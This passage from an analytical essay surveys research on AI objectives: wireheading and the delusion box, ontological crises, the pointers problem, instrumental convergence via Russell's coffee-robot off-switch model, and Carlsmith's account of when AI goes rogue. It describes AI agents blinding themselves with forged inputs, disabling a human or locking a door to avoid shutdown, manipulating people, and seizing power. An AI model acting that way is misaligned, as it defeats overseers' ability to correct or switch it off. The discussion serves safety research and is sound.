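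The three objectives usually favour the same actions, because the normal way to get pictures of trees is to keep the trees alive. But suppose the machine can either patrol for fires, which gives the forest a 90 per cent chance of surviving, or tape a photograph of trees over its lens, which gives it a 60 per cent chance. If u is 1 for a living forest, or for a picture of one, and 0 otherwise, the observation maximiser scores patrolling at 0.9 and the photograph at 1, while the world-state maximiser scores them at 0.9 and 0.6.

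### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turns the example of the taped photograph into a general model. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box to run. The agents are idealised versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and could not run on a real computer.

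Take the reward maximiser first, with a maximum reward of 1 per step. Let p be the probability that it gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth more than p. Leaving the box alone is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

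p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the forester's button gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that it has one. If the average is 0.9, it has to be about 91 per cent sure. The agent can become that confident through experience, so high honest rewards only delay its use of the box.

Their observation maximiser gets one point when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose that earning the point through honest work would take ten steps, while forging the observations would take three and would work with probability p. The work is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and the forgery more than p × 2⁻³, so the agent forges its observations if p is above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent.

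The reward maximiser needs to replace only its reward and could still receive accurate pictures of a burning forest, whereas the observation maximiser has to replace the pictures, so it blinds itself. Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser to a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason. They argue that if other things in the environment can alter its program, and so could take away its reward, it would behave just like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

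One agent in their paper mostly leaves the box alone even though its utility depends only on its history. It seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and forged inputs rule out very few. An objective about inputs can therefore lead an agent to keep observing the real world, but this agent would not reliably protect a forest, because it might burn the trees down if it expected to learn more from the fire.

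Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as arguments, not proofs. The results apply only to agents that work out which actions bring the most reward and then take them, and training a system with rewards does not necessarily produce such an agent. On Byrnes's account of credit assignment, for example, the girl whose brain rewarded her for picturing a fed child came to want the child to be fed.

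Using a delusion box is different from exploiting a badly chosen measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as interfering with the measurement itself, and treats reward hacking as a broader term that includes exploiting a measurement that works as designed but captures the aim poorly. Planting fast-growing weeds because the score counts green pixels would be ordinary reward hacking. Better measurement would help with the weeds but not with the photograph, because the machine could cover a better camera too.

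### Utility calculated from a model

In 2012, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an answer that he called a model-based utility function. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the model. This is the world-state design, and it resists the delusion box because the history includes the agent's own actions. A machine that has taped a photograph of trees over its lens has a record of doing so, so its model predicts pictures of trees whether or not the forest is on fire. The pictures are therefore no longer evidence about the forest, and the probability that the forest survives stays at 0.6.

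Hibbard (2013) illustrates the idea with his own case in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife, and his world-model predicts that he would stop valuing them if he were addicted. The mother who refuses heroin for her children's sake reasons in the same way.

Hibbard's proposal was one of several that gave AIXI-like agents something other than reward to maximise. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later defined a general class of utility functions that includes them. Hibbard admits that his version needs an accurate model, but he thinks agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, like that of a person who may shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

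That seems right about pistols, where the mistake soon becomes obvious, but it is less reassuring about large-scale outcomes. An agent can check its model only against what it observes, so the model might predict every picture the camera will ever take and still be wrong about the forest in 200 years. The formula also assumes that u can be applied to whatever states the model contains. But designers have to define u using particular concepts, and the agent may stop using those concepts as it learns.

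### When the picture of physics changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its list of what exists, has changed and its goal refers to things on the old list.

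Reward maximisers and observation maximisers do not have this problem, because their set of possible inputs stays the same even if their beliefs about physics change. De Blanc still rejects them because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for that change.

His solution is to translate the new states into the old ones. For each new state s′, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state s. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

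u_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × u_old(s)

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what actions will do and what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first models the corridor as having four positions, then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched the two ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the old third position, the new fourth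 position would get a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

In the corridor example, almost everyone can see the right answer before the program finds it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also treats two states as equivalent because they play similar roles in prediction, even though such states do not always matter equally.

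### Paperclips in a world of quantum fields

Suppose the designers of a paperclip maximiser define u(s) as the number of paperclips in state s. At first, its world-model is a list of solid objects, each with a shape and a material. The maximiser then studies physics and develops a much better model that describes the world as quantum fields. The new model contains no list of objects, so there is nothing for u to count.

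What happens next depends on details that "maximise paperclips" leaves out. If the program counts entries labelled "paperclip", every state now scores 0 and the maximiser has no reason to choose one action over another. If it scores states with the old model and predicts with the new one, it needs some way to connect the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that any agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, which contain objects like tables and chairs, because it cannot calculate everything at the finest level. A maximiser that understood field theory would therefore probably still plan in terms of wire and factories.

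The natural way to connect the two models is to look for patterns in the fields that behave as paperclips do in the old model, keeping their shape, springing back when bent and holding sheets of paper together. The paperclips in a box on a desk would still count as paperclips, so the change of physics would not affect most ordinary judgements.

Problems arise in cases that the old model never had to settle. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms. If a thousand atoms in the right shape also count as a paperclip, the same gram could make 10¹⁹ of them. The original definition doesn't specify whether these count, because nobody who wrote it was thinking about clips too small to see. Averaging over the two readings, as de Blanc's formula does, makes little difference. If the translation gives the tiny clips only a 1 per cent chance of counting, a gram of them still counts as much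 as 10¹⁷ ordinary paperclips. The objective is proportional to the number of clips, so an obscure question of definition largely determines what the maximiser builds.

People have been through similar changes and kept most of their values. Someone who learns that her kitchen table is mostly empty space still wants to keep the table. De Blanc suggests finding out how humans manage this, since nobody has written down the procedure. They may manage it partly because few people want as many tables as possible, so they seldom have to decide how small something can be and still count as a table.

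### The pointers problem

In the corridor example, the designer wrote both models and could compare them. When a system learns its own world-model, the designer has no list of what the model contains. Turner's programmer wanted to count trees but could not say in advance where the concept of a tree would form. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) finds a related difficulty in human values themselves.

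He concludes that human values take latent variables as their inputs, meaning things that a world-model infers and the senses don't register directly. Trees and cars are latent variables, and so is whether a smiling person is really happy. He rules out sense data because he values the happiness of people he will never meet, and complete physical states because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

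A latent variable belongs to a particular model and may not correspond to anything outside that model. Suppose a man wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are happy would not satisfy him. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what state of the world would satisfy him. Wentworth asks which things in the world, if any, a model's variables point to, and what makes that connection correct.

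Trees are a more hopeful case. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn about one tree by examining another, so even an alien with a very different world-model would find the pattern useful. The same is true of ordinary paperclips. It may be less clearly true of happiness, and even less clearly true of "a good future for humanity", though many people who care about large-scale outcomes would describe their aim in such words.

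An optimiser given human values inherits human mistakes about the world if it uses the human world-model. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the things humans value.

Asking people what they prefer doesn't easily solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer massacres that go unreported. The AI could instead ask people to rank its actions, but they would then have to foresee each action's consequences.

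Another limit of watching how people behave is that their choices reveal nothing about how they value what they cannot affect. Someone who cares about a galaxy that no signal from Earth can reach acts exactly as she would if she didn't care. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* uses the term underdetermination for the general problem that many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. The problem is worst for remote outcomes, because people make few choices that affect them and rarely learn how those choices turned out.

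### Human development as an existence proof

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, that nobody knows how to use rewards, sensory inputs or loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce) to make a system's goals point at particular things in its environment. Developers can train a system only on signals they can record, and any webcam picture that looks right could come from a world that is terrible for everyone outside the frame. He thinks researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He also accepts that human goals ended up pointing at the environment, at least in part.

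Turner and Pope reply that human development achieves this routinely. A child is born with reward circuits that respond to local signals, and most children grow up to love particular people, not just the sight and sound of them. If Turner is right that genes cannot access learned concepts, people come to value their brothers without any gene specifying "my brother" as a thing to value. Turner also responds to Yudkowsky's challenge by arguing that nobody knows how to make a trained system care specifically about its sense data or its reward either, so he sees no reason to treat that as the normal result of training.

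They think a child's development is better evidence about AI than evolution is. Evolution changes genomes over many generations, whereas a child, like an artificial network, learns within one lifetime through many small updates.

The two sides' claims conflict less than they seem to, and both could be true. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to give a system a goal of the designer's choosing. Turner and Pope say that learning from rewards often produces goals about real things.

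Humans are good evidence for the second claim. Most people care about more than their own experiences, as Rowland's survey suggests, and some want things to happen after they die. They learned to care about these things from local signals such as sweetness, pain and other people's faces. A learner whose rewards depend entirely on local signals can therefore acquire an objective about something it will never observe.

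Human development shows that rewards can produce goals about the world, but it is much weaker evidence that a designer could choose those goals. Parents try for years to pass on their values to children whose inborn circuits closely resemble their own, and many of those children adopt quite different values. The same process leads one person to love forests and another to love football, while engineers who want a guardian for one particular forest need a process that reliably produces that goal. Psychopathy suggests that the result also depends on inborn social responses, which an artificial system will not have unless someone finds out how they work and builds them in.

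Some critics doubt that the mechanisms that form human values would still produce decent values in a mind far more capable than ours. One participant in the debate replied that no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that use the same aerodynamics as birds' wings can. The comparison is encouraging, but engineers could scale up flight because they had learned how lift works, and nobody understands nearly as well how human values develop.

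### Ngo on scale

An objective can refer to the world and still be small, like a mother's wish for her son to be safe at school. Richard Ngo treats scale as a separate matter. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks agency down into six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
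- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
- **Coherence:** the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satnav has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers round traffic jams. Humans have all six, but unevenly. They follow rules as well as pursuing outcomes, and their desires often conflict.

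Developers always train AI systems in settings smaller than the world, so no system gets direct practice at pursuing goals that span centuries. Ngo argues that such goals may appear anyway, because an agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, and concepts extend to new cases. A system that learned in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the simulated things' real counterparts. A system that was always rewarded for gathering resources might learn the goal of gathering as many as possible. Ngo gives the example of a person pulled out of a simulation into a real world much like it. She would presumably still want good food and close relationships, even though her beliefs about what exists had changed radically.

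Ngo's main evidence is humans. People spend their lives trying to influence the whole world through science, business or politics, and some hope to have an effect over thousands of years, although evolution never selected significantly for concern about events several centuries away. Ngo also expects developers to encourage this kind of generalisation, because a system that runs a company has to weigh worldwide effects over years or decades.

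The human example is better evidence that a non-human optimiser could have goals about large-scale outcomes than that it will. Some people's goals have extended to the far future, but scope insensitivity suggests that most people's concern grows little with the size of an outcome. People who do have large-scale goals often acquired them through an argument or a community.

Ngo takes seriously the possibility that very intelligent systems will be less focused on large-scale goals than humans are. He suspects that agency has to develop through training and does not come with intelligence. He also points out that humans took over the planet without a centuries-long plan, because many people each expanded their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. Evolution also gave people a direct drive for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their pursuit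 of power comes from reasoning about distant goals.

In the comments on his essay, Ngo adds that a goal may apply only within an ordinary context. A man who wants to put a cup on a table has a particular cup, table and range of actions in mind. If it turned out that he had to bring about world peace first, he would give up. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anyone thinks of the goal as maximising the probability of coffee. Ngo suggests that a large-scale goal is one with an "ignore context" mental tag. Some humans have goals like that, and he is unsure whether AI systems will have them by default.

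One commenter thought this was a difference in agency rather than goals. A system that proves a theorem by thinking and a system that first turns the galaxy into a computer may both have the goal of proving the theorem. But if the first system's objective covers only proofs found by thinking, the galaxy would be irrelevant to it however well it planned. In the world-state formula, the two systems then have different functions u.

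Two years later, in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo (2022) defined a system's goals as the outcomes that it robustly represents as having high value, which may differ from whatever its developers rewarded. In that version, he argued that goals which generalise to large scales would eventually guide most of an advanced system's behaviour. Later versions, written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, instead use the term "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of task or in unprecedented situations.

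The new term seems to be an improvement. Ngo had already conceded that "large-scale" might be the wrong word, because he meant how an agent thinks of its goal as well as how big the goal is. A preference about the year 2300 can be large in scale but narrow in scope, if the person would drop it as soon as it required doing something unusual. But the new term doesn't show that training will produce broad goals or strengthen the analogy with humans.

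### The paperclip maximiser and the total utilitarian

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case of broad scope, since its objective applies everywhere and has no upper limit. In the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith points out that it looks a lot like a total utilitarian, who ranks worlds by their total welfare. Both add up one kind of thing across the whole universe and, given enough power, would in theory replace everything else with the most efficient version of that thing. For a utilitarian who counts only pleasure, this would be "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are not an efficient way to produce either pleasure or paperclips, so both objectives would be better served by using the atoms for something else.

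The resemblance is in the form of the objective. Carlsmith argues that choosing a better thing to maximise would not remove the feature that makes the maximiser dangerous to anyone in its way. A universe full of pleasure may still be far better than one full of paperclips, and he himself prefers happier universes.

Carlsmith thinks human values also include what he calls niceness, which means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. A total utilitarian would regret the waste, and would stop it if powerful enough. Carlsmith says most rankings of whole worlds conflict with this kind of tolerance, because the rankings don't depend on who owns what.

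A world-state objective can take such boundaries into account. Carlsmith grants that someone could rank worlds by how well people respect one another's rights, though he rarely finds anyone who does. An optimiser with that objective would still differ from a nice person, who may refuse to break into a garage even to prevent two other break-ins. People who have preferences about large-scale outcomes usually also have preferences like this about their own conduct. If someone multiplies her concern for one stranger by a million, part of her motivation comes to resemble the optimiser's, but her preferences about her own conduct still restrain her.

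### Which human concepts an optimiser needs

The world-state formula requires a world-model, a function u and a way to choose the action with the highest score. It does not include many familiar parts of human motivation. An optimiser could have them, but only if its designers or training put them there.

Satiation is a good example, because a reward with a limit sounds safer than one without. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave artificial agents three needs, each starting an episode at 0.5. The agents received a reward whenever the sum of the squares of their needs fell, which resembles Juechems and Summerfield's rule that reward is a reduction in distance from a goal. The sum starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the agents can never earn more than 0.75 in an episode by satisfying their needs. They also received a reward of up to 1 for a task that required finding a key, unlocking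 a door and reaching a goal.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Without it, the agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and with it, in only 2. In a second task the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. In the layouts that Metoyer checked, the best strategy was still to go to the goal after pressing the reset once or twice. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than learned to exploit the reset. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, they learned the task in every run. A limit on reward therefore does not guarantee that a learner will turn to its real task once it reaches that limit.

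Boredom keeps people from repeating one activity for ever when they could be learning something new. An optimiser can get the same benefit by calculation. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a method that makes 100 clips an hour, and an untested method has a 10 per cent chance of making 200 and otherwise makes 50. Testing the new method for an hour loses 35 clips on average, because the expected output is 65 instead of 100. The test then gains an average of 10 clips for every remaining hour, so the maximiser should run it if more than three and a half hours of production will remain afterwards. Once no test is expected to raise total output, the maximiser has no reason to stop repeating the same method.

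Pride may get a human through the first chemistry class on the way to becoming a doctor. A world-state maximiser can choose the class because it helps lead to that outcome, without any immediate reward. Training may still need something like pride, since learners have trouble connecting an early step with a much later reward, and developers often add small rewards along the way. These rewards help a system learn, but it need not value them once it can plan.

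People also have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants to lose his craving. An optimiser with one consistent objective has no conflicting desire to reject, but it can still use its current objective to assess a proposed change to that objective. A paperclip maximiser would normally score becoming a staple maximiser badly, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

| Human concept | What it does in people | What an optimiser needs |
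|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Pulls a person towards things, more or less strongly depending on hunger, stress and cues | A ranking that determines its actions; the pull itself is a feature of human design |
| Pleasure | Makes having or imagining something feel good | Nothing similar; a high score need not feel like anything |
| Satiation | Ends a desire when the body has had enough | Nothing similar; designers can put a ceiling on an objective, but it does not follow from having one |
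| Boredom | Turns people away from repetition | A way to judge when new information is worth its cost, but no dislike of repetition |
| Pride | Rewards the first steps of a long plan straight away | Nothing similar, if it can choose a step for its distant results |
| Wanting to want | Lets people endorse some of their desires and resist others | Nothing similar, if its objective is consistent; it can judge any change by its present objective |

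## Mistakes made by reading human motives into other systems

A paperclip maximiser has no reason to stop making paperclips, because its objective includes neither boredom nor a need for purpose. Someone who imagines being one will probably feel bored after the first thousand paperclips and wonder what they are for. She can easily mistake these reactions for the maximiser's, because imagining oneself in someone else's place usually works. Humans share a brain architecture and most of their inborn rewards, so what one person would do is a fair guide to what another would do.

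### How projection works

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, explains the error by describing how people look for solutions. Suppose a tribe knows that food will soon run short. One member might propose that every couple stop at one child. It would not occur to her that everyone could have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat each other's children, especially the girls. Her brain searches for options she would rank highly, and it is efficient partly because it never generates most of the others.

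How an option ranks depends on the searcher's standards, so a process with different standards from a person's may quickly find a plan that never occurred to her. If she asks herself what that process will do, she searches by her own standards and mistakes her favourite answer for a prediction.

People seldom make this mistake openly. According to *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, someone who hears that an AI may not reason as they do rarely gives up their conclusion. They find a new argument for it, such as a reason why any intelligent system would have to agree with them. They no longer assume outright that the AI reasons like them, but their prediction is the same and just as likely to be wrong.

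Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to argue this way because speakers benefited from persuading the tribe that the tribe's interests required what the speakers wanted, and that people argue best for what they honestly believe. One reader doubted the second claim, since most people detect lies only about as well as chance. If listeners can't tell who is lying, honest belief gives a speaker less of an advantage.

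### Beetles that ate their young

Before the mid-1960s, some biologists expected predators to limit their own breeding so that they would not exhaust their prey. They thought groups whose members held back would outlast groups that ate everything. But within each group, animals that breed freely leave more offspring than those that hold back, and selection between groups would have to be extremely strong to overcome this.

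*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes how the biologist Michael Wade later created such conditions in the laboratory. He repeatedly selected populations of flour beetles that had few adults. The adults came to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restrain their breeding.

In hindsight, it is easy to explain why the beetles evolved cannibalism rather than restraint. Wade's procedure favoured anything that kept the number of adults low. Restraint would have done this but put the beetle that held back at a disadvantage, whereas a cannibal gets a meal and removes competitors of its own young. Yudkowsky thinks the two mutations would be about equally simple, so there was no reason to expect restraint to appear first.

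The experiment is good evidence that selection can meet a criterion in a way nobody intended, but weaker evidence about why the earlier biologists expected restraint. Yudkowsky infers that they liked the idea and then found arguments for it, and one reader complained that he was explaining their failure in hindsight.

Another reader objected that humans short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and prevented the slaves from having children. So even humans do not reliably choose the decent plan of one child per couple. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing what would occur to his readers, and that people usually project the habits of rich modern societies.

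### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that artificial intelligences have much less in common than humans do. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Even if we count only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim that all minds do a certain thing has that many chances to be false, so it is much safer to claim that at least one does. The claim that every sufficiently intelligent system would see that paperclips are pointless is almost certainly wrong about some of them.

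This is a strong argument against claims about all minds, but we can infer little from the number about the AI systems people are likely to build. Nearly all strings of a million letters are gibberish, yet nearly all books make sense, because writers don't pick letters at random. Developers also choose selectively, by training systems on particular data and keeping the useful ones.

Yudkowsky advises working out what a mind will do from how it is made. By that reasoning, a system's training on human writing is some reason to expect it to resemble humans, at least partly.

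### Ambitious machines and kind ones

People often object that fears about AI come from projection. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that these fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Humans resent servitude and compete for rank, but they have a long history of competing with each other, which a machine built to sort parcels lacks. The machine would not necessarily hate its owners just because a person in its position would.

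People can make the same mistake when their predictions are hopeful. They may expect a machine to be grateful to its makers, to be satisfied with a million paperclips, or to feel sorry for anyone who gets in its way. Projection is harder to recognise when its conclusion is welcome, so someone who dismisses the idea of a vengeful robot may still assume that a robot would listen to reason.

Showing that a machine lacks human motives also doesn't show that it would be harmless. One of Yudkowsky's readers hoped that many different minds would converge on the same objective values. Yudkowsky answered that a paperclip maximiser and a cheesecake maximiser would both want to survive and to capture all the resources in the universe, but each would prefer the other dead. Seeking the same means would not give them the same values. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents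 with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

### The coffee robot

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people who expect machines to seek power confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, the two go together in primates because intelligence helped our ancestors gain rank and reproduce, but AI systems do not need a survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection.

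Zador and LeCun also compared other intelligent animals and concluded that dominance-seeking depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. According to *The Selfish Machine*, this kind of argument oddly implies that humans might have to fear intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy but not intelligence they built themselves.

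When LeCun posted the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a small mathematical model. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves their exchange. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some probability q that a human will switch it off first, but it can press a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the robot will certainly deliver it unless the human intervenes, then

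value of leaving the human alone = 1 − q

value of pressing the button = 1

The robot presses the button however small q is. It has no fear of death, no hatred and no interest in power, so evidence about elephants and testosterone does not affect the result.

Zador and LeCun answered by adding things to the model. Zador said that attacking humans is risky because they might retaliate. LeCun said that designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of the objective, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If an attack fails with probability r and the designers subtract a penalty c for attempting it, the value of pressing the button becomes

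1 − r − c

The robot now leaves the human alone if r + c is greater than q. When q is 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough even if attacks never fail.

Russell thought this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about his model, though a penalty does change it, as his critics said. But the penalty covers only the actions that designers thought of. If the robot can lock the kitchen door without a penalty, it gets the full value of 1 without touching the button. Zador had suggested that a powerful enough robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone, and Russell pointed out that designers want to prevent that too.

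LeCun thought designers could correct such problems as they appeared. He noted that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his own view, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users.

LeCun's other reply was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is an important limit on Russell's argument, but it only applies to small goals. A machine built to keep a forest alive for 200 years has a reason to keep itself running for most of that time, and a paperclip maximiser never finishes. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for large-scale objectives.

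LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. That may be true of orangutans, but if a planner assigns coffee a value of 1 and can get it only by staying switched on, then staying switched on also has a value of 1. LeCun seems to make the mistake he warned against by reading an animal's motives into a machine.

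The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a conclusion closer to LeCun's. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that people use the word "goal" both for the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, and for the narrow, context-dependent goals of digital systems. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly argues that properly designed systems need not develop a drive to survive, because people set and control their goals. This seems right if the system treats being switched off as the end of the job, but Russell's argument applies if it treats that as a failure. Boudry's distinction does not settle which kind of goal future training will produce.

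The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the central question was whether people can make machines' objectives match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but that Russell was not. Alex Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, often agreed with Russell and Bengio in his later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, but thought the exchange was so confused that it might mislead newcomers.

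### Six clashes of intuition

Byrnes expects future AI to be ruthless, but he thinks people have good reason to find this strange. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces six disagreements to Approval Reward, the inborn reward for being well thought of. He thinks this reward operates so constantly that people mistake its effects for features of minds in general.

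The first disagreement is about changing one's values. Most people accept that their values will change as they get older, and many welcome it. A planner that wants to cure cancer would resist a change to its values, just as a paperclip maximiser would resist becoming a staple maximiser. Byrnes thinks people are more relaxed about this because they judge their own desires mostly by what their friends and heroes would admire, and those people may admire open-mindedness.

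People also feel that their considered desires come from a better source than their urges. A funder of AI safety work told Byrnes that urges come from human nature and desires from reason. Someone who believes this may expect an AI to reflect on its crude objective and adopt a better one. Byrnes expects that reflection would only make an AI without Approval Reward better at pursuing the objective it already has.

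Helpfulness and deference are a third source of disagreement. The AI researcher Paul Christiano says that if normal people were trying to help some creatures and found that the creatures really disliked the help, they would try something else. Byrnes agrees, but he thinks they would do so because they care about others' approval. A machine that had worked out the best future for those creatures would have no such reason to change its plan. He also doesn't think developers could easily train such a reason into it. He expects that if they secretly rewarded a robot whenever they noticed it following rules, it would learn to want to be noticed following them.

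The fourth mistake concerns unpopular plans with distant benefits. Byrnes points out that in films, villains make most of the clever plans, while heroes help the friend in front of them. In *Avengers: Infinity War*, the heroes could save trillions of lives by letting a friend sacrifice himself, as he is begging to do. They refuse, and the film presents this as the right decision. A planner that ranked outcomes by the number of lives saved would choose the sacrifice.

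Fifth, people in well-run countries tend to think that laws and institutions keep society stable. Byrnes thinks institutions work mainly because something like 99 per cent of people take pride in following norms and will go out of their way to punish those who don't. This majority can control the 1 per cent who cause trouble. He doubts that any existing institution could keep society stable if large numbers of AI systems joined it and none of them had this pride.

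The last disagreement is about exploiting people. Most of us think it's abnormal to treat a person like a car engine, as a mechanism to manipulate for our own benefit. Byrnes thinks we should expect a mind without human social motives to do this by default, and that concern for people is what needs an explanation.

These comparisons are useful even if Byrnes's theory of the brain is wrong. Somebody who thinks that sympathy and approval have separate causes, or that people learn both, could make nearly all the same predictions about a machine that lacked them, so the comparisons are not much evidence for the circuit he proposes. Byrnes also doubts whether it would be safe to build Approval Reward into an AI, which might fool the people whose approval it was built to seek. One reader said he had made himself more selfish by replacing the people whose approval he imagined with a fictional character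 he chose.

### Systems trained on human text

The six predictions are about machines without human social motives, and they may not fully apply to language models. Developers first train these models to continue text that people wrote, so Byrnes finds it unsurprising that they often behave as if they had something like Approval Reward. He took no position on whether this would last as the models became more capable, because he did not expect them to lead to human-level general intelligence. If they do, whether this behavior lasts will be one of the most important questions.

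Carlsmith points out that our ancestors had no concept of fitness for natural selection to build on, whereas a language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before most of the training that shapes its conduct. The model might understand honesty without being motivated to be honest, but the later training can at least build on a concept the model already has.

He also thinks many people who worry about AI use evidence inconsistently. They take a chatbot's bizarre behavior in a new situation as evidence that its motives are alien, so they should take decent behavior in a new situation as evidence against that.

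However, a system that resembled humans would not necessarily be kind, because human writing is full of deceit, revenge and the fear of death. A model that had picked up the fear of death might resist being switched off without any of the reasoning in Russell's example.

Attributing human motives to a language model is easier to justify than attributing them to evolution or a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky objects to anthropomorphism because the other system's causes are too different from ours to justify the prediction. But a language model is trained on human writing, and could have acquired human motives, or at least human patterns of behaviour, from it.

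### How human-like safe motives need to be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. They think a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something worthless to humans.

Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible but doubts the conclusion. He accepts that a system that optimised the long-term future extremely hard would need almost exactly the right values. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power or resist correction. Safety would then depend mostly on how the system ranks actions and much less on how it ranks outcomes centuries away.

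Even an odd motive can lead an AI to refuse. Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers, which mislabel some doctored pictures that would fool no human but can still be reliable enough for practical use. Similarly, an AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty and still behave well in every situation it actually meets.

According to Carlsmith, whether a system goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the steps required to do so, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power it would gain. A system with strange tastes and little ambition might be content to do as people ask, just as someone who only wants neat stacks of paperclips in his garage doesn't threaten anyone.

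This has several problems, most of which Carlsmith admits. A system that also has a long-term goal may look for a way to reach it that its other motives don't rule out, as the coffee robot did when it locked the door. Strange motives are also harder for people to predict. Developers who train a system to be "honest" will expect it to apply the word as they would, and may not discover the difference until it matters. Carlsmith says that relying on such motives in systems smarter than humans seems extremely dangerous, and that he would want to move quickly to some better arrangement. He was about to join Anthropic, which builds AI systems, but was writing in a personal capacity.

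### Preferences of language models

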